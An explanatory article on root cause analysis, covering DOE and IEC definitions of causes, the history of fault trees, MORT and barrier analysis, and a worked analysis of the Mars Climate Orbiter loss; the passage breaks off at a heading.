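# Root cause analysis and its use in rail, aviation, nuclear power, cars, healthcare and AI

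## What is root cause analysis, and what counts as a root cause?

Root cause analysis (RCA) is a family of methods for working back from a failure to the conditions that produced it, so that people can change those conditions and keep the failure from happening again. The methods differ a good deal but share this aim. Investigators use them on train collisions, aircraft crashes, reactor faults, car defects and injuries to hospital patients, and more recently on incidents involving AI systems.

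The official definitions are loose for that reason. *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies the term to "any systematic process that identifies factors that contributed to a particular event". It describes a dozen groups of techniques, from asking "why?" repeatedly to drawing fault trees and event charts. Analysts usually apply them to failures but can also apply them to successes. A glossary from the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, also allows any method, but only if it finds the causal factors whose correction would prevent the accident from recurring (DOE, 2006).

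Rail, aviation, nuclear power, car making and healthcare all use root cause analysis. In each, people, machines and written rules depend on one another, and the worst failures are rare but do great damage. Investigators can't wait for enough meltdowns or collisions to reveal a pattern, so they need to learn as much as they can from each one.

### Words for failures and safeguards

*Accident and Operational Safety Analysis*, EZ-pdh's course text for engineers, defines an accident as an unexpected event with an unwanted outcome. In ordinary use the word also implies that somebody or something came to harm. DOE's *Causal Analysis* (2024), the department's current standard on the subject, uses "incident" for both accidents and lesser occurrences. It defines an incident as an unwanted change in equipment, people or organisation that exceeds "established significance criteria", so an organisation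 decides in advance how serious a change must be to count as one. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a jackhammer stopping just short of a live cable.

A barrier is anything physical, procedural or organisational that people rely on to stop a hazard from causing harm. DOE's examples include shielding, fences, work permits, supervision and training. Since any one barrier can fail, designers put several in a row, and when an incident happens, at least one was missing or failed. A corrective action is a change meant to keep an identified cause from recurring.

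### Direct, contributing and root causes

DOE's *Root Cause Analysis Guidance Document* (1992) concisely defines three terms for causes. The department's Office of Nuclear Energy wrote it to go with a DOE order on reporting mishaps. DOE has since archived the guide, but its 2024 standard keeps the same three terms. The guide's section *Overview of Occurrence Investigation* gives the definitions and illustrates them with a leak and a "misalignment", meaning a system that an operator has set up wrongly.

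| Term | Definition, in short | The leak | The misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The cause that directly resulted in the occurrence | The problem in the component that leaked | The operator's error in the alignment |
| Contributing cause | A cause that contributed, but would not have caused the occurrence by itself | Poor training in detecting leaks and responding to them | Too many distractions at shift change |
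| Root cause | The cause whose correction would prevent this and similar occurrences | Managers did not make sure that maintenance was under control | A training programme that left operators unsure of procedures and willing to accept distractions |

Suppose the direct cause of the leak was a failed seal. Replacing the seal stops this leak but does little to prevent the next one. Someone may have used the wrong material or skipped preventive maintenance, and either lapse could go unnoticed because managers did not control maintenance well enough. Correcting that root cause would also protect seals on other pumps. By DOE's definition, a root cause has implications for a broad group of possible occurrences, not only the one under investigation. In another standard a year later, DOE (1993) wrote that root causes "explain why direct causes existed".

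The contributing cause is outside this line of causes. The badly trained operators were slow to notice the leak or handled it poorly, which made the event more severe than it had to be, but they did not make the seal fail. In the other example, the distractions came before the error and made it more likely, so in 1992 "contributing" covered both kinds of influence. DOE's 2024 definition mentions only causes that raise the likelihood of an incident. Read literally, it would leave out the operators' training, although that would still count as a "causal factor", DOE's general term for whatever led to an incident or significantly influenced its severity. The wider 1992 sense seems more useful, since an incident's severity often determines whether it is a nuisance or a disaster.

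### The counterfactual test

Investigators usually identify causal factors with a counterfactual test. Something is a causal factor if, without it, the failure would not have happened or would have been milder.

The test is easy to state, and it lets in a great deal. A worked example in DOE's 2024 standard shows how much. A pipefitter with a jackhammer, at work indoors where the plans called for a sump (a pit that collects liquid), struck a 13.2-kilovolt electrical cable. The analysis turned up, among other things, the following:

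- The design put the sump directly above the cable.
- The pipefitters and their planner did not know that digging indoors required a permit, so nobody applied for one.
- The crew worked from preliminary drawings and had none that showed the building as it actually stood.
- Earlier changes to the electrical system had never reached the engineering drawings, because nobody had a channel for passing them on.
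- An environmental group that should only have supported the project had taken over its design, and had removed the safety review from the task.
- No rule required hazard controls for jackhammering, and the pipefitter wore no protection suited to a live cable.

If the sump had been somewhere else, the jackhammer would not have hit the cable. A permit would probably have prompted a search for buried lines, and a safety review might well have caught the problem before work began. All three pass the test, though with different degrees of confidence. Protective equipment passes only in the weaker sense, because the pipefitter would still have hit the cable, but with less danger to himself.

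The test is harder to apply to the drawings. In the example, the crew did not fetch the engineering drawings, and the drawings were out of date. Correcting only one of these failures might have changed nothing, because fetching the drawings would have helped only if they were current, and updating them would have helped only if the crew fetched them. Testing one factor at a time would then wrongly rule out both. Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. The practical remedy is to test such factors together as well as separately.

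The counterfactual test can also count too many things as causes. The jackhammer would not have struck a live cable if the building had not needed a sump, if the current had been off, or if the pipefitter had not come to work that day, yet no investigator would put these in a report. The test separates what mattered from what did not, but it does not rank the causes or identify one as the root.

### Choosing the root, and knowing when to stop

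DOE's 1992 definition selects the root cause partly by whether it can be fixed. It defines the root cause as the most fundamental aspect of the cause "that can logically be identified and corrected". Whether a cause can be corrected depends on budgets, powers and techniques as much as on the event, and also on who would do the correcting. For small investigations, DOE now specifies who. An "apparent cause" must, among other conditions, be one that local or facility management has the control to fix.

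DOE shows the same preference in how it treats weather. A storm that floods a building passes the counterfactual test, and DOE's catalogue of causes includes a code for weather. But in a note beside the code, DOE warns that weather is "what" happened and not "why". If the facility was not ready for the storm, the analyst should look at the design or at how managers handled change, because people can correct a problem such as a bad drain but can't prevent a storm.

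In the cable case, a foreman could make sure his crew asks for permits. The engineering office could set up a channel for changes to the drawings, and site managers could stop a support group from running construction work. Someone further up might want to know why the managers had allowed it. Given the same facts, each of these people could name a different root cause without being wrong, because calling something a root cause involves a judgement about what can change, and through whom. Later terminology partly reflects this. The 1992 guide referred to "the" root cause, while DOE's 2024 standard refers to "root causes". Some critics go further and deny that root causes exist.

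Every cause has a cause of its own. Factor tree analysis, one of the methods in the 2024 standard, starts from the idea that causes and effects form "an infinite chain". Every investigation therefore needs a stop rule, an explicit or tacit criterion for when to stop looking for further causes. DOE stated one in 1992 when it defined the root cause as "the stopping point in the assessment phase". On its own this is circular, because the investigator is supposed to stop at the root cause, which is defined as the place to stop. An investigator can apply the definition only because a root cause must also be correctable.

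Tacit stop rules are more worrying. In the "five whys", the analyst keeps asking why each answer was so, and DOE describes the questioning as sufficient "once it becomes difficult to respond to the next why question". That point depends on what the people in the room know, so a team of electricians and a team of managers would stop in different places. DOE accepts the method for apparent causes but does not prefer it for root causes. In its 1993 standard, DOE remarked that root causes are typically correctable "without additional research or analysis". That may well be true of most causes that investigators report, but it could also reflect a subtler tendency to stop at problems for which they already have a remedy. Time and money also limit the analysis. DOE wants the effort to match the seriousness of the event, so a minor incident gets a shorter chain of causes.

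This close tie between cause and remedy is deliberate. When DOE revised its standard, it removed the sample corrective actions from its descriptions of causes, reasoning that an analyst who struggles to think of a corrective action has probably not found an actionable cause yet. This is a sensible working rule because it sends analysts back to the evidence when all they have is "human error". But it can also lead them to overlook a real cause that has no known remedy.

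By definition, correcting a root cause would prevent recurrence, so an investigator who names one is also making a prediction, which is still untested when the report comes out. DOE describes the purpose of root cause analysis more carefully, as minimising the likelihood of recurrence, which is a more realistic goal.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Root cause analysis starts from something that has already happened, and IEC limits its standard to analysis of that kind. In hazard analysis, by contrast, a designer works out what could go wrong with a system that has not failed and may not exist yet. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the effects.

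Some tools serve both design and investigation. IEC notes that analysts can adapt several root cause techniques for use during design, and DOE recommends also using FMEA after an incident, with the information the incident revealed. The two tasks differ mostly in the evidence available. A designer has to weigh many possible failures by likelihood and severity, while an investigator has records, witnesses and damaged equipment from one sequence of events that actually happened.

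That is an advantage, but it also exposes the investigator to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The cable example seems to include a small case of this. The analysis records that the pipefitter "did not elect to wear appropriate PPE" (personal protective equipment). According to the next column of the same table, this was because the job required no hazard controls. The drawings did not show the cable either. To a reader who knows about the 13.2-kilovolt cable, the pipefitter seems to have chosen badly, but he may not have seen that there was a choice to make.

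### Cause and fault

Root cause analysis is not meant to assign blame. IEC states that its techniques "are not designed to assign responsibility or liability". The two are easy to confuse because courts also use the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but for" test, to decide whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. In a negligence case, however, a court must also decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, because its aim is to establish who should answer for the harm. An investigator is looking for a condition that someone can change.

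The two searches can reach different answers, and a lawsuit can end in full compensation without removing the hazard. The lack of a channel for updating the drawings could be the best candidate for a root cause even if nobody at the site had a duty to create one and nobody was legally at fault. If the pipefitter had broken a clear rule, he might be at fault and his employer might dismiss him, but the next person with a jackhammer would still be working above the same cable with the same drawings.

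In practice, finding causes is less separate from assigning blame than the standards suggest. Many of the causes in DOE's catalogue are labelled LTA, for "less than adequate", as in "Human Performance LTA" or "Corrective maintenance LTA". The phrase implies that somebody failed to meet a standard, and a manager who reads that maintenance was poorly controlled will not take it as a neutral statement about causation. DOE's list of analysis methods also includes a "Human Performance Culpability Evaluation", a decision tree for judging how culpable the individual or team is and how culpable the organisation is. This evaluation is separate from root cause analysis, but employees who know that both may follow the same incident have a reason to be careful about what they tell the investigators.

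## Where did the method come from?

Between the late 1940s and the mid-1970s, American weapons and nuclear engineers developed many of the techniques now used for root cause analysis. The weapons engineers wanted to find faults in systems that had not failed yet, and accident investigators later adopted their tools. Other techniques came from manufacturing, including Toyota's five whys and the fishbone diagram.

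### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the oldest of these techniques. It starts with the ways each part could fail and works out the effects. According to TU Delft's *History of Safety Science*, a US military document first described it in the late 1940s, and it became widely known through the Apollo space programme in the 1960s. In the modern version, engineers also score each failure for severity, frequency and how likely existing controls are to miss it. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number", which they use to decide what to fix first.

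The method is thorough but follows one failure at a time. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000), a course by a safety engineer, calls it a "bottom up single thread analysis". It suits systems in which one broken part can do the damage. In a missile system, designers had already added safeguards against single failures, so much of the remaining danger came from combinations of failures. These are hard to list from the bottom up. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that could fail together, and most of those double failures would be harmless.

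The US Air Force could not wait to learn from experience which failures were dangerous, because a single accidental launch of a nuclear missile would have been intolerable. Missiles had already exploded by accident in New Jersey in 1958, and TU Delft lists those explosions among the accidents that prompted the search for a new method.

### The fault tree

Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis while studying the launch control system of Minuteman, the Air Force's new intercontinental missile. Ericson credits the method to H. A. Watson, who worked on it with A. Mearns around 1961. Bell delivered its study in September 1962, and its explanation of the method survives because Boeing reprinted it a year later in the *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*.

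Bell's engineers reversed the direction of the analysis. They began with the event they wanted to prevent, asked what could bring it about, and repeated the question for each answer until they reached individual components. This meant they did not have to analyze the many failures that had nothing to do with a launch.

To explain the idea, they used a household hot-water tank. The unwanted event, F, is that the tank bursts. A gas burner heats the water, a thermostat and a controller turn the gas off, and a relief valve lets out excess pressure. Four failures matter:

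- A: the relief valve does not open.
- B: the temperature sensor does not signal the controller.
- C: the controller does not operate the gas valve.
- D: the gas valve does not close.

Any one of B, C and D is enough to leave the burner on, so they feed an OR gate. The tank bursts only if the relief valve has also failed (A), so A and the output of the OR gate feed an AND gate. In Boolean algebra, where a plus sign means OR and multiplication means AND, the whole tree is F = A(B + C + D).

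An engineer who examined the parts one by one could miss this. A stuck relief valve has no visible effect while the thermostat works. If the gas valve sticks, the relief valve opens and floods the basement, so the household knows to turn off the gas. Bell's engineers pointed out that the tank is more likely to burst if the relief valve fails first, because nobody then gets a warning.

How long a fault goes unnoticed matters as much as how often it occurs, and Boeing added a formula for this. If two faults occur at rates λ₁ and λ₂ and last for times τ₁ and τ₂ before someone repairs them, they coincide at a rate of roughly λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂), provided that both are rare. Suppose the heating control fails once in ten years and the relief valve once in twenty. If the owner tests the valve once a year, a failure may last a year, and the two faults will coincide about once in 200 years. With monthly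 tests, the figure is about once in 2,400 years, although neither part has become more reliable. (Both figures ignore the short time for which the heating fault lasts.)

With the algebra, analysts could also see when one failure would disable several safeguards. Suppose failure A disables two safeguards at once, while B disables only the first and C only the second. An accident requires both safeguards to fail, which is written (A + B)(A + C) and simplifies to A + BC. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 100, an analyst who treats the safeguards as independent gets an accident probability of about 1 in 2,500. The true figure is slightly over 1 in 100, because A alone is enough. Boeing warned its contractors that overlooking a shared failure at an AND gate always makes a system look safer than it is.

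Bell's engineers assumed that components failed at a constant rate, which left out early defects and wear. They warned that people tend to trust figures once they have them, "forgetting their shaky foundations". The diagram is useful even without figures, because it shows which failures have to coincide.

### From Minuteman to aircraft and reactors

Bell had studied only the launch controls, but by 1963 Boeing's contract required fault trees for the wider weapon system. The trees had to cover both inadvertent launches and "faulty" ones, meaning authorised launches that put an armed warhead outside its specified area. Seven contractors, including Boeing, analysed the equipment they supplied, and an integrating contractor combined the results. Corrective action was part of the method from early on, as the plan called for probabilities and a list of the failures that contributed too much to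 them, with recommended changes.

The work also showed that safety competed with readiness. Engineers had added a launch-enabling system to Minuteman as extra protection against accidents, but designed it to fail in the armed state so that it would not make the missiles more vulnerable to enemy action. As a result, many single faults could arm it, and Bell's tree for that system consisted largely of OR gates. TU Delft records that critics of the method's use against unauthorised launches feared delays in an emergency.

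These trees mostly left out human actions. Boeing defined a fault as a malfunction from any cause "excluding human intervention", and started the analysis from a system that was "properly connected and properly operated". This made circuits manageable to study, but it excluded much of what accident investigators would later want to know.

David Haasl, an engineer at Boeing, recognised the method's wider value in 1963. Engineers presented the first technical papers on it at a system safety conference in Seattle in June 1965, and Ericson dates Boeing's first use of it on commercial aircraft to about 1966.

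Boeing's guide *Fault Tree for Safety* explains why aircraft designers needed more than reliability figures. If a fuel line leaks, a reliability engineer asks whether the engine will still run within its limits. A safety engineer also has to consider fire, lost range, uneven thrust and the loss of whatever the engine drives. By then Boeing also included human error in its analysis, and used flight simulators to estimate how often crews would cope with an emergency. The guide reports that the Air Force rated Minuteman its "safest" intercontinental missile as a result of this work. However, Boeing was promoting its own method, and comparing Minuteman with other missiles can't show how much of the rating was due to the fault trees rather than the rest of its design.

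The nuclear power industry began using fault trees in the 1970s. From 1975, Haasl helped teach a course on them to more than 200 staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which turned the course material into a handbook.

### Putting an accident in order

An investigator using a fault tree puts the accident at the top, draws every way it could have happened, and uses the evidence to rule out branches. Ericson lists accident investigation and root cause analysis among the uses of fault trees.

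But a basic fault tree shows little about time. An AND gate shows that two conditions must exist together, but not which came first or what anyone knew in between. In one of Boeing's own examples, an aircraft lands on a slippery runway in a strong crosswind, its anti-skid unit fails, and it starts to leave the runway. The pilot could correct this, but an engine fails at that moment. If the engine had failed before touchdown, the pilot would have planned the landing around it and might have kept the aircraft on the runway. The failures are the same in both cases, but their order is different. Boeing later added special gates for sequences, but a tree is still an awkward way to describe a series of events.

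At the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Ludwig Benner plotted events along a timeline, with a separate line for each person or object involved. Readers could then see what each was doing at the same moment. He called this multilinear event sequencing, and later developed it into sequentially timed events plotting (STEP).

The closely related events and causal factors chart adds the conditions that explain each event. *Event and Causal Factors Charts*, in *System Safety for the 21st Century*, says that the idea "can probably be traced back" to Benner and others at the NTSB. Investigators start the chart while they are still collecting evidence, which helps them organise what they have, and they put a shorter version in the final report.

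### Johnson's tree

William Johnson brought these techniques together for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear weapons programme and much of the country's reactor research. His Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) appeared in a February 1973 report. According to the NRI Foundation, which publishes material on MORT, the tree was at first a graphical index to that report. A later manual condensed the report's 450-page main text into 42 pages of questions.

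MORT is a single ready-made tree for any accident, whereas engineers drew Watson's trees afresh for each system. *Management Oversight and Risk Tree*, in *System Safety for the 21st Century*, puts its size at about 1,500 basic items. The loss is at the top. One main branch covers assumed risks, meaning those managers had knowingly accepted. The other covers oversights and omissions, and divides into the specific controls that failed and the management arrangements behind them.

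An investigator works down the tree and judges whether each item was adequate. For specific controls, the investigator asks whether a barrier existed, whether people used it, and whether maintenance, inspection and supervision were good enough. For management, the investigator examines policy, hazard analysis, and how managers learned of problems and assessed risks. Johnson's work already used the label "less than adequate", which also appears in DOE's catalogue of causes.

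This structure moved attention away from the operator. In MORT, a finding that the operator made a mistake leads to further items on selection, training, procedures, motivation and supervision, and from there to the managers responsible for them, whereas an ordinary inquiry could stop at the mistake. The tree also has a symbol for things that contributed to an accident without being wrong, such as a worker standing in the path of a moving load because the job put him there.

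*Accident/Incident Investigation Manual* (Johnson, 1975) made the reasoning explicit by telling investigators that when an accident happens, "it is usually the system that failed". Johnson wrote it for the Energy Research and Development Administration, which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission and later became part of DOE. He divided causal factors into direct, contributing and systemic. The systemic factors are the features of the organisation that let the other two arise or go uncorrected, and they are close to what DOE called root causes in 1992. Johnson distrusted the word "cause" on its own because it suggested a degree of proof that an accident seldom allows, so he preferred "probable causes", always in the plural.

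The agency had practical reasons for such an elaborate aid. Its work ranged from reactors to road vehicles, and it had too few serious accidents to justify full-time investigators, so it had to train people who normally did other jobs. The manual gave them concepts that would fit almost any event. Johnson also quoted the National Safety Council's view that accident investigation in industry had hardly progressed in a decade or two.

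Still, the tree emphasizes management by design, so finding management failures with it is weak evidence that management was the main problem. Johnson offered his remark about the system as a reminder and gave no figures. The tree has about 1,500 places to look, so an investigator who already knows something went wrong will almost always find something less than adequate. The tree makes it harder to overlook a factor, but the investigator still has to show that the factor made a difference.

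### Changes, energy and barriers

Johnson's manual also includes change analysis, in which an investigator compares the accident with an occasion when the job went well and looks for the cause among the differences. The technique came from management consulting. Charles Kepner and Benjamin Tregoe, whose firm dates from 1958, taught managers to find the cause of a problem by comparing the situation with a similar one that did not have it. The latest edition of their book on the subject is *The New Rational Manager* (2021).

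A hot-water tank that has worked for ten years may burst a week after a new thermostat is fitted, partly because its relief valve has been stuck for most of that time. Comparing the tank with its condition a month earlier would point to the thermostat but not reveal the stuck valve. Johnson saw the danger of stopping too early. He noted that people sometimes call the change "the cause" when it is only one element in the sequence.

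The idea of energy and barriers came from research on injuries. James Gibson, a psychologist, and William Haddon, a physician, treated injury as the transfer of more energy than the body can withstand. TU Delft credits an earlier version of this idea to a writer named DeBlois, about 40 years before. Gibson classified injuries by the type of energy, such as kinetic, thermal, chemical or electrical. Investigators could then trace the energy from its source to the person it hurt.

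Haddon added a matrix with rows for the time before, during and after the event, and columns for the person, the source of harm and the physical and social surroundings. For a chemical spill, the first row might contain proper labelling, the second an emergency shutdown and the third decontamination. Investigators had tended to look only at what set off an accident. The matrix also made them look for ways to limit the harm once it had begun.

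Barrier analysis combines these ideas into a method that investigators can use on site. EG&G Idaho's *Barrier analysis*, a guide written to support MORT, breaks an accident down into a harmful energy or environmental condition, a target, and the barriers that should have kept them apart. In DOE's jackhammer case, the energy was the current in the cable and the target was the pipefitter. The missing barriers included a digging permit, a safety review and protective equipment. Of these, the pipefitter controlled only the protective equipment.

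## How is a root cause analysis carried out, step by step?

In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, because its navigators had unknowingly used thruster data in the wrong units. The mistake is easy to explain, and investigators documented the events around it in detail, so the case shows what each step of an analysis adds.

The official account of the loss is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). The board reached its findings through individual brainstorming and group discussion. Chris Johnson later applied more formal techniques to the same loss in *The Detection, Reduction and Mitigation of Failure in Safety-Critical Systems* (2000). He is a computer scientist, not the William Johnson who designed MORT.

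### The failure

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft. The orbiter controlled its orientation with internal flywheels. Pressure from sunlight made the wheels build up momentum, so small thrusters fired periodically to let them slow down. Each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course, which the navigators had to allow for.

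A ground program called Small Forces calculated the impulse of each firing (its force multiplied by its duration) and wrote the result to a file. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, appeared in the file as 10. The navigation software read that as 10 newton-seconds and underestimated the impulse by a factor of 4.45.

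Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The navigators had aimed for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest. It came in at about 57 km, below the 80 km that engineers thought was the lowest it could survive. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through and went into orbit around the Sun.

### Preserving the evidence

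Investigators first secure any evidence that could change or disappear. After a crash on Earth, that includes wreckage and marks on the ground. NASA had only tracking data, thruster files, software, specifications, e-mails and people's memories. In a software failure, it is especially important to copy the data and the exact version of the program before anyone corrects either.

On 29 September engineers discovered the mismatch in units. Navigators then repeated their calculation with the corrected thruster values and all the data up to the loss of signal, and got the figure of 57 km. Without the original data, they could have shown that the units were wrong, but not that the mistake was large enough to destroy the spacecraft.

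Chris Johnson warns that an early explanation can narrow the later search. According to a news report, *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, about ten navigation specialists at JPL began work the morning after the loss and reported the cause the following Wednesday. NASA did not set up its own board until 15 October, so the board already had an explanation when it started. Johnson doesn't accuse the engineers or the board of narrowing the search, but he notes that the board's first report dealt almost exclusively with faults the engineers had already identified.

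### Building the events and causal factors chart

On an events and causal factors chart, time runs from left to right. Each event has its own box, described with one noun and one active verb, and a date or quantity if possible. Conditions such as bad weather or tiredness go in ovals attached to the events they influenced. The main line of events leads to the accident, and secondary lines above it show what led to particular events.

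The first version is only an outline. Chris Johnson's began with the launch and continued past the loss to the discovery of the software error. He later added the design decisions that came before the launch. The table below sets out the main events in the same way, using the board's findings.

| Date | Event | Conditions that help explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Developers write Small Forces with output in pound-seconds | They have too little training in the interface specification |
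| 11 December 1998 | NASA launches the orbiter | A new operations team takes over, with no navigators from the development team |
| First four months | Navigators estimate the effect of firings from e-mailed notices | Format errors make the thruster files unusable |
| During the flight | Thrusters fire 10 to 14 times as often as navigators expect | The solar array is asymmetrical, and engineers have dropped a daily turn meant to cancel the effect |
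| April 1999 | Navigators notice anomalies in the thruster files | Tracking from Earth reveals little of a sideways push |
| 15 September | The team makes its fourth course correction | Different navigation methods disagree about the path, and nobody has resolved this |
| 16–23 September | The team does not make a fifth correction | It has no tested procedure or criteria for deciding on one |
| 23 September | The signal stops four minutes after the engine starts | The orbiter is far lower than the navigators estimate |

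It is not always obvious whether to record something as an event or a condition. For example, the project had no systematic analysis of what could go wrong. An investigator could record that as a condition, or could record the decision not to do the analysis as an event. Chris Johnson found little guidance on this in the manuals. He recorded it as a decision so that investigators could ask who made it and why. The choice matters because the next step usually tests only the events, so an investigator could easily overlook a condition.

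### Applying the counterfactual test

The investigator now works backwards from the loss and applies the counterfactual test to each event. The last radio signal is easy to rule out, because NASA would have lost the orbiter even if it had never received that signal. Chris Johnson therefore calls it "contextual", meaning it helps tell the story but did not cause the loss.

He also calls the launch contextual because it was normal, intended behaviour, even though the orbiter would not have been lost at Mars if it hadn't been launched. Excluding normal behaviour keeps the list of causes manageable, but it adds a second test to the counterfactual one, and that test depends on what the investigator considers normal.

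The asymmetrical solar array was also an intended part of the design, but he counts it as causal. A rough calculation supports him. The orbiter arrived about 170 km too low. If the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, the expected number would have put the orbiter only 12 to 17 km too low. It would have passed more than 200 km above Mars, and the team might never have learned that its units were wrong. The calculation is rough because navigators were also correcting the course, but it suggests that the wrong units alone might not have destroyed the spacecraft.

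The fifth course correction is harder to judge. Chris Johnson first labelled the event "TCM-5 is discussed but not executed" (TCM-5 was the project's name for the manoeuvre). He then realised that this combined two events, and that only the decision not to carry out the correction needed testing. He classed that decision as causal because he thought the correction would probably have saved the mission. But this assumes that the team would have carried it out correctly and in time. About an hour before arrival, the navigators calculated that the orbiter could pass as low as 110 km, which was alarming but still above the lowest survivable altitude. The team might have decided against a correction even if it had been well prepared.

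How the investigator words an event can also change the result. Chris Johnson judged that reporting the file format problem through JPL's formal system might not have prevented the loss. Elsewhere he argues that if the navigators had reported the discrepancy in the navigation data, there was a good chance that someone would have dealt with it. An investigator who recorded both as "problem not reported" would have to give the same answer for both when asking whether reporting would have helped.

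He ends up with eight causal events. Two concern the wrong units, one when the software was written and one when it was used. The others are the asymmetrical array, the cancelled daily turn, limited independent testing, the small number of staff who moved from development to operations, the lack of a prior hazard analysis, and the missing fifth correction. He says that the loss "would not" have happened without the wrong units, but for most of the other events he says only that it "might not" have happened without them.

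### Listing the barriers

Barrier analysis adds the safeguards that should have stopped the error and explains why they did not. Some safeguards are missing from a first chart because an unused safeguard produces no event to record. The hazard here was a destructive entry into the atmosphere, and the target was the orbiter. The explanations below come from the board and from Chris Johnson's barrier tables.

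| Barrier | What happened | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Interface specification | Developers did not follow the required units | They had too little training in its importance, and nobody audited the software against it |
| Software testing | Developers apparently did not test the ground software from end to end | They did not recognise it as critical to the mission |
| The orbiter's own data | The orbiter calculated its velocity changes correctly and sent them to Earth, but nobody compared them with the tracking data early on | Navigators did not know until long after launch that it sent them |
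| Tracking from Earth | Navigators saw discrepancies but did not resolve them | Most of the thrust was across the line of sight, and the team did not know the spacecraft well |
| Problem reporting | Navigators relied on e-mail instead of the formal system | Some staff did not understand its purpose, and managers did not encourage its use |
| Fifth course correction | The team discussed it but did not make it | The team had not prepared for it, and the onboard schedule left no time |

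The tracking barrier failed partly because of the direction of the thrust. Navigators measured how fast the orbiter was moving towards or away from Earth from the Doppler shift, the change in the frequency of its radio signal caused by that motion. Most of the thrust was perpendicular to the line between the orbiter and Earth, so it had little effect on the frequency. It was also perpendicular to the flight path, in the direction that brought the orbiter closer to Mars.

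The barriers failed in different ways, which affects the choice of remedy. The specification was correct, so rewriting it would not have helped. The tracking showed that something was wrong, but the team needed a way to follow up the warning. A fifth correction was possible in principle, but it would not have helped without preparation.

Inadequate training helps explain several of these failures. Chris Johnson is wary of this explanation because organisations often choose more training as a cheaper substitute for fixing design or management. He prefers to ask why the existing training had not worked. The operations project was also short of staff. It was running three Mars missions at once, and before arrival the orbiter's navigation depended on a team leader and one navigator. The two of them would have found it hard to pursue an unexplained discrepancy even if they had known the spacecraft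 better.

### Comparing the mission with earlier ones

For change analysis, the obvious comparison was Mars Global Surveyor, which NASA had launched in 1996 and was still operating. Its solar arrays were symmetrical, and the navigators expected the new orbiter to resemble it, so they had little reason to expect so many thruster firings. Engineers knew about the new orbiter's imbalance and had originally planned to turn the spacecraft through 180 degrees each day to cancel it. They later decided the turns were unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

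The organisation had also changed. According to NASA, this was JPL's first mission to move so few developers into an operations team that ran several missions. The navigators had not attended the main design reviews or helped test the ground software. Someone who had worked on both the design and the flight might have connected the cancelled turn with the odd thruster data, but the new arrangement made it less likely that anyone would.

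Chris Johnson reports that, in 1999 prices, developing the earlier lander Mars Pathfinder cost $196 million, while the Climate Orbiter and its sister craft, the Mars Polar Lander, cost $188 million together. Spending on project management fell from $11 million to $5 million. These cuts help to explain why the project was short of people to check the work, though they do not prove that a lack of money caused the loss.

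An investigator can also compare a project with the policy it was supposed to follow. NASA was then building spacecraft under a policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", which encouraged smaller missions and new technology. Chris Johnson points out that the policy still called for hazard analysis and aimed to prevent any single human mistake from causing a mission to fail. Against that standard, the missing analysis stands out more than the solar array. NASA's missions differ so much that none of these comparisons is the only correct one, and an investigator who uses just one can miss important changes.

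### Drawing a fault tree

NASA's board found no fault tree for either the orbiter or the lander. It recommended one for the rest of the lander's mission and suggested bringing in an outside expert, perhaps from the nuclear industry, if JPL lacked the skills.

A small fault tree for the orbiter shows what the method would have added. Its top event is the loss of the spacecraft, and it has four basic events. The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from the investigation.

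- W: wrong thruster data reach the navigators (0.01).
- A: the team misses check A, which means noticing that the data disagree with the tracking (0.1).
- B: the team misses check B, which means tracing the disagreement to its source (0.2).
- N: the team makes no late course correction (0.5).

The team has to pass both checks to find the error, so failing either one leaves it undetected. A and B therefore feed an OR gate. Its output joins W and N at an AND gate, because NASA loses the orbiter only if the data are wrong, the error goes undetected and nobody corrects the course. In the notation Bell's engineers used, the tree is W(A + B)N. On the real mission, the navigators passed check A but not check B.

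The next step is to find the minimal cut sets. A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. Multiplying out the formula gives WAN + WBN, so the minimal cut sets are {W, A, N} and {W, B, N}. The group {W, A, B, N} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because either A or B could be left out.

If the events are independent, the chance of passing both checks is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves a 0.28 chance that the error goes undetected. The probability of losing the orbiter is then:

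0.01 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.0014

The cut sets give the same answer. Their probabilities are 0.0005 and 0.001, which add up to 0.0015. This sum double-counts the cases in which the team misses both checks, so the analyst subtracts their probability, 0.0001, to get 0.0014.

If either check could find the error on its own, the team would miss the error only if it missed both checks, and the OR gate would become an AND gate. The chance of missing the error would fall from 0.28 to 0.02, and the risk of loss from 0.0014 to 0.0001. An analyst who assumed that the two checks backed each other up, when both were needed, would underestimate the risk by a factor of 14.

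The late course correction raises a different problem. The calculation treats it as an independent safeguard that works half the time, but a team that has not found the error may see no reason to correct the course. If an undetected error always means no correction, the probability of N is 1 whenever the error is undetected:

0.01 × 0.28 × 1 = 0.0028

The risk has doubled, although none of the equipment has become less reliable. The fifth correction is still in the plan, but it doesn't protect against this error. In the real case, the dependence was strong but not total, because late tracking data showed the orbiter coming in lower than planned, though nobody knew why. With partial dependence and the other numbers unchanged, the risk would be between 0.0014 and 0.0028.

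Failures can also depend on each other through a common cause. The board found that the software developers needed more training in following the specification and in end-to-end testing. In a larger tree, the coding error and the missed test would be separate events, but the same lack of training could cause both. Boeing warned its contractors about this kind of shared failure.

### Naming the root cause

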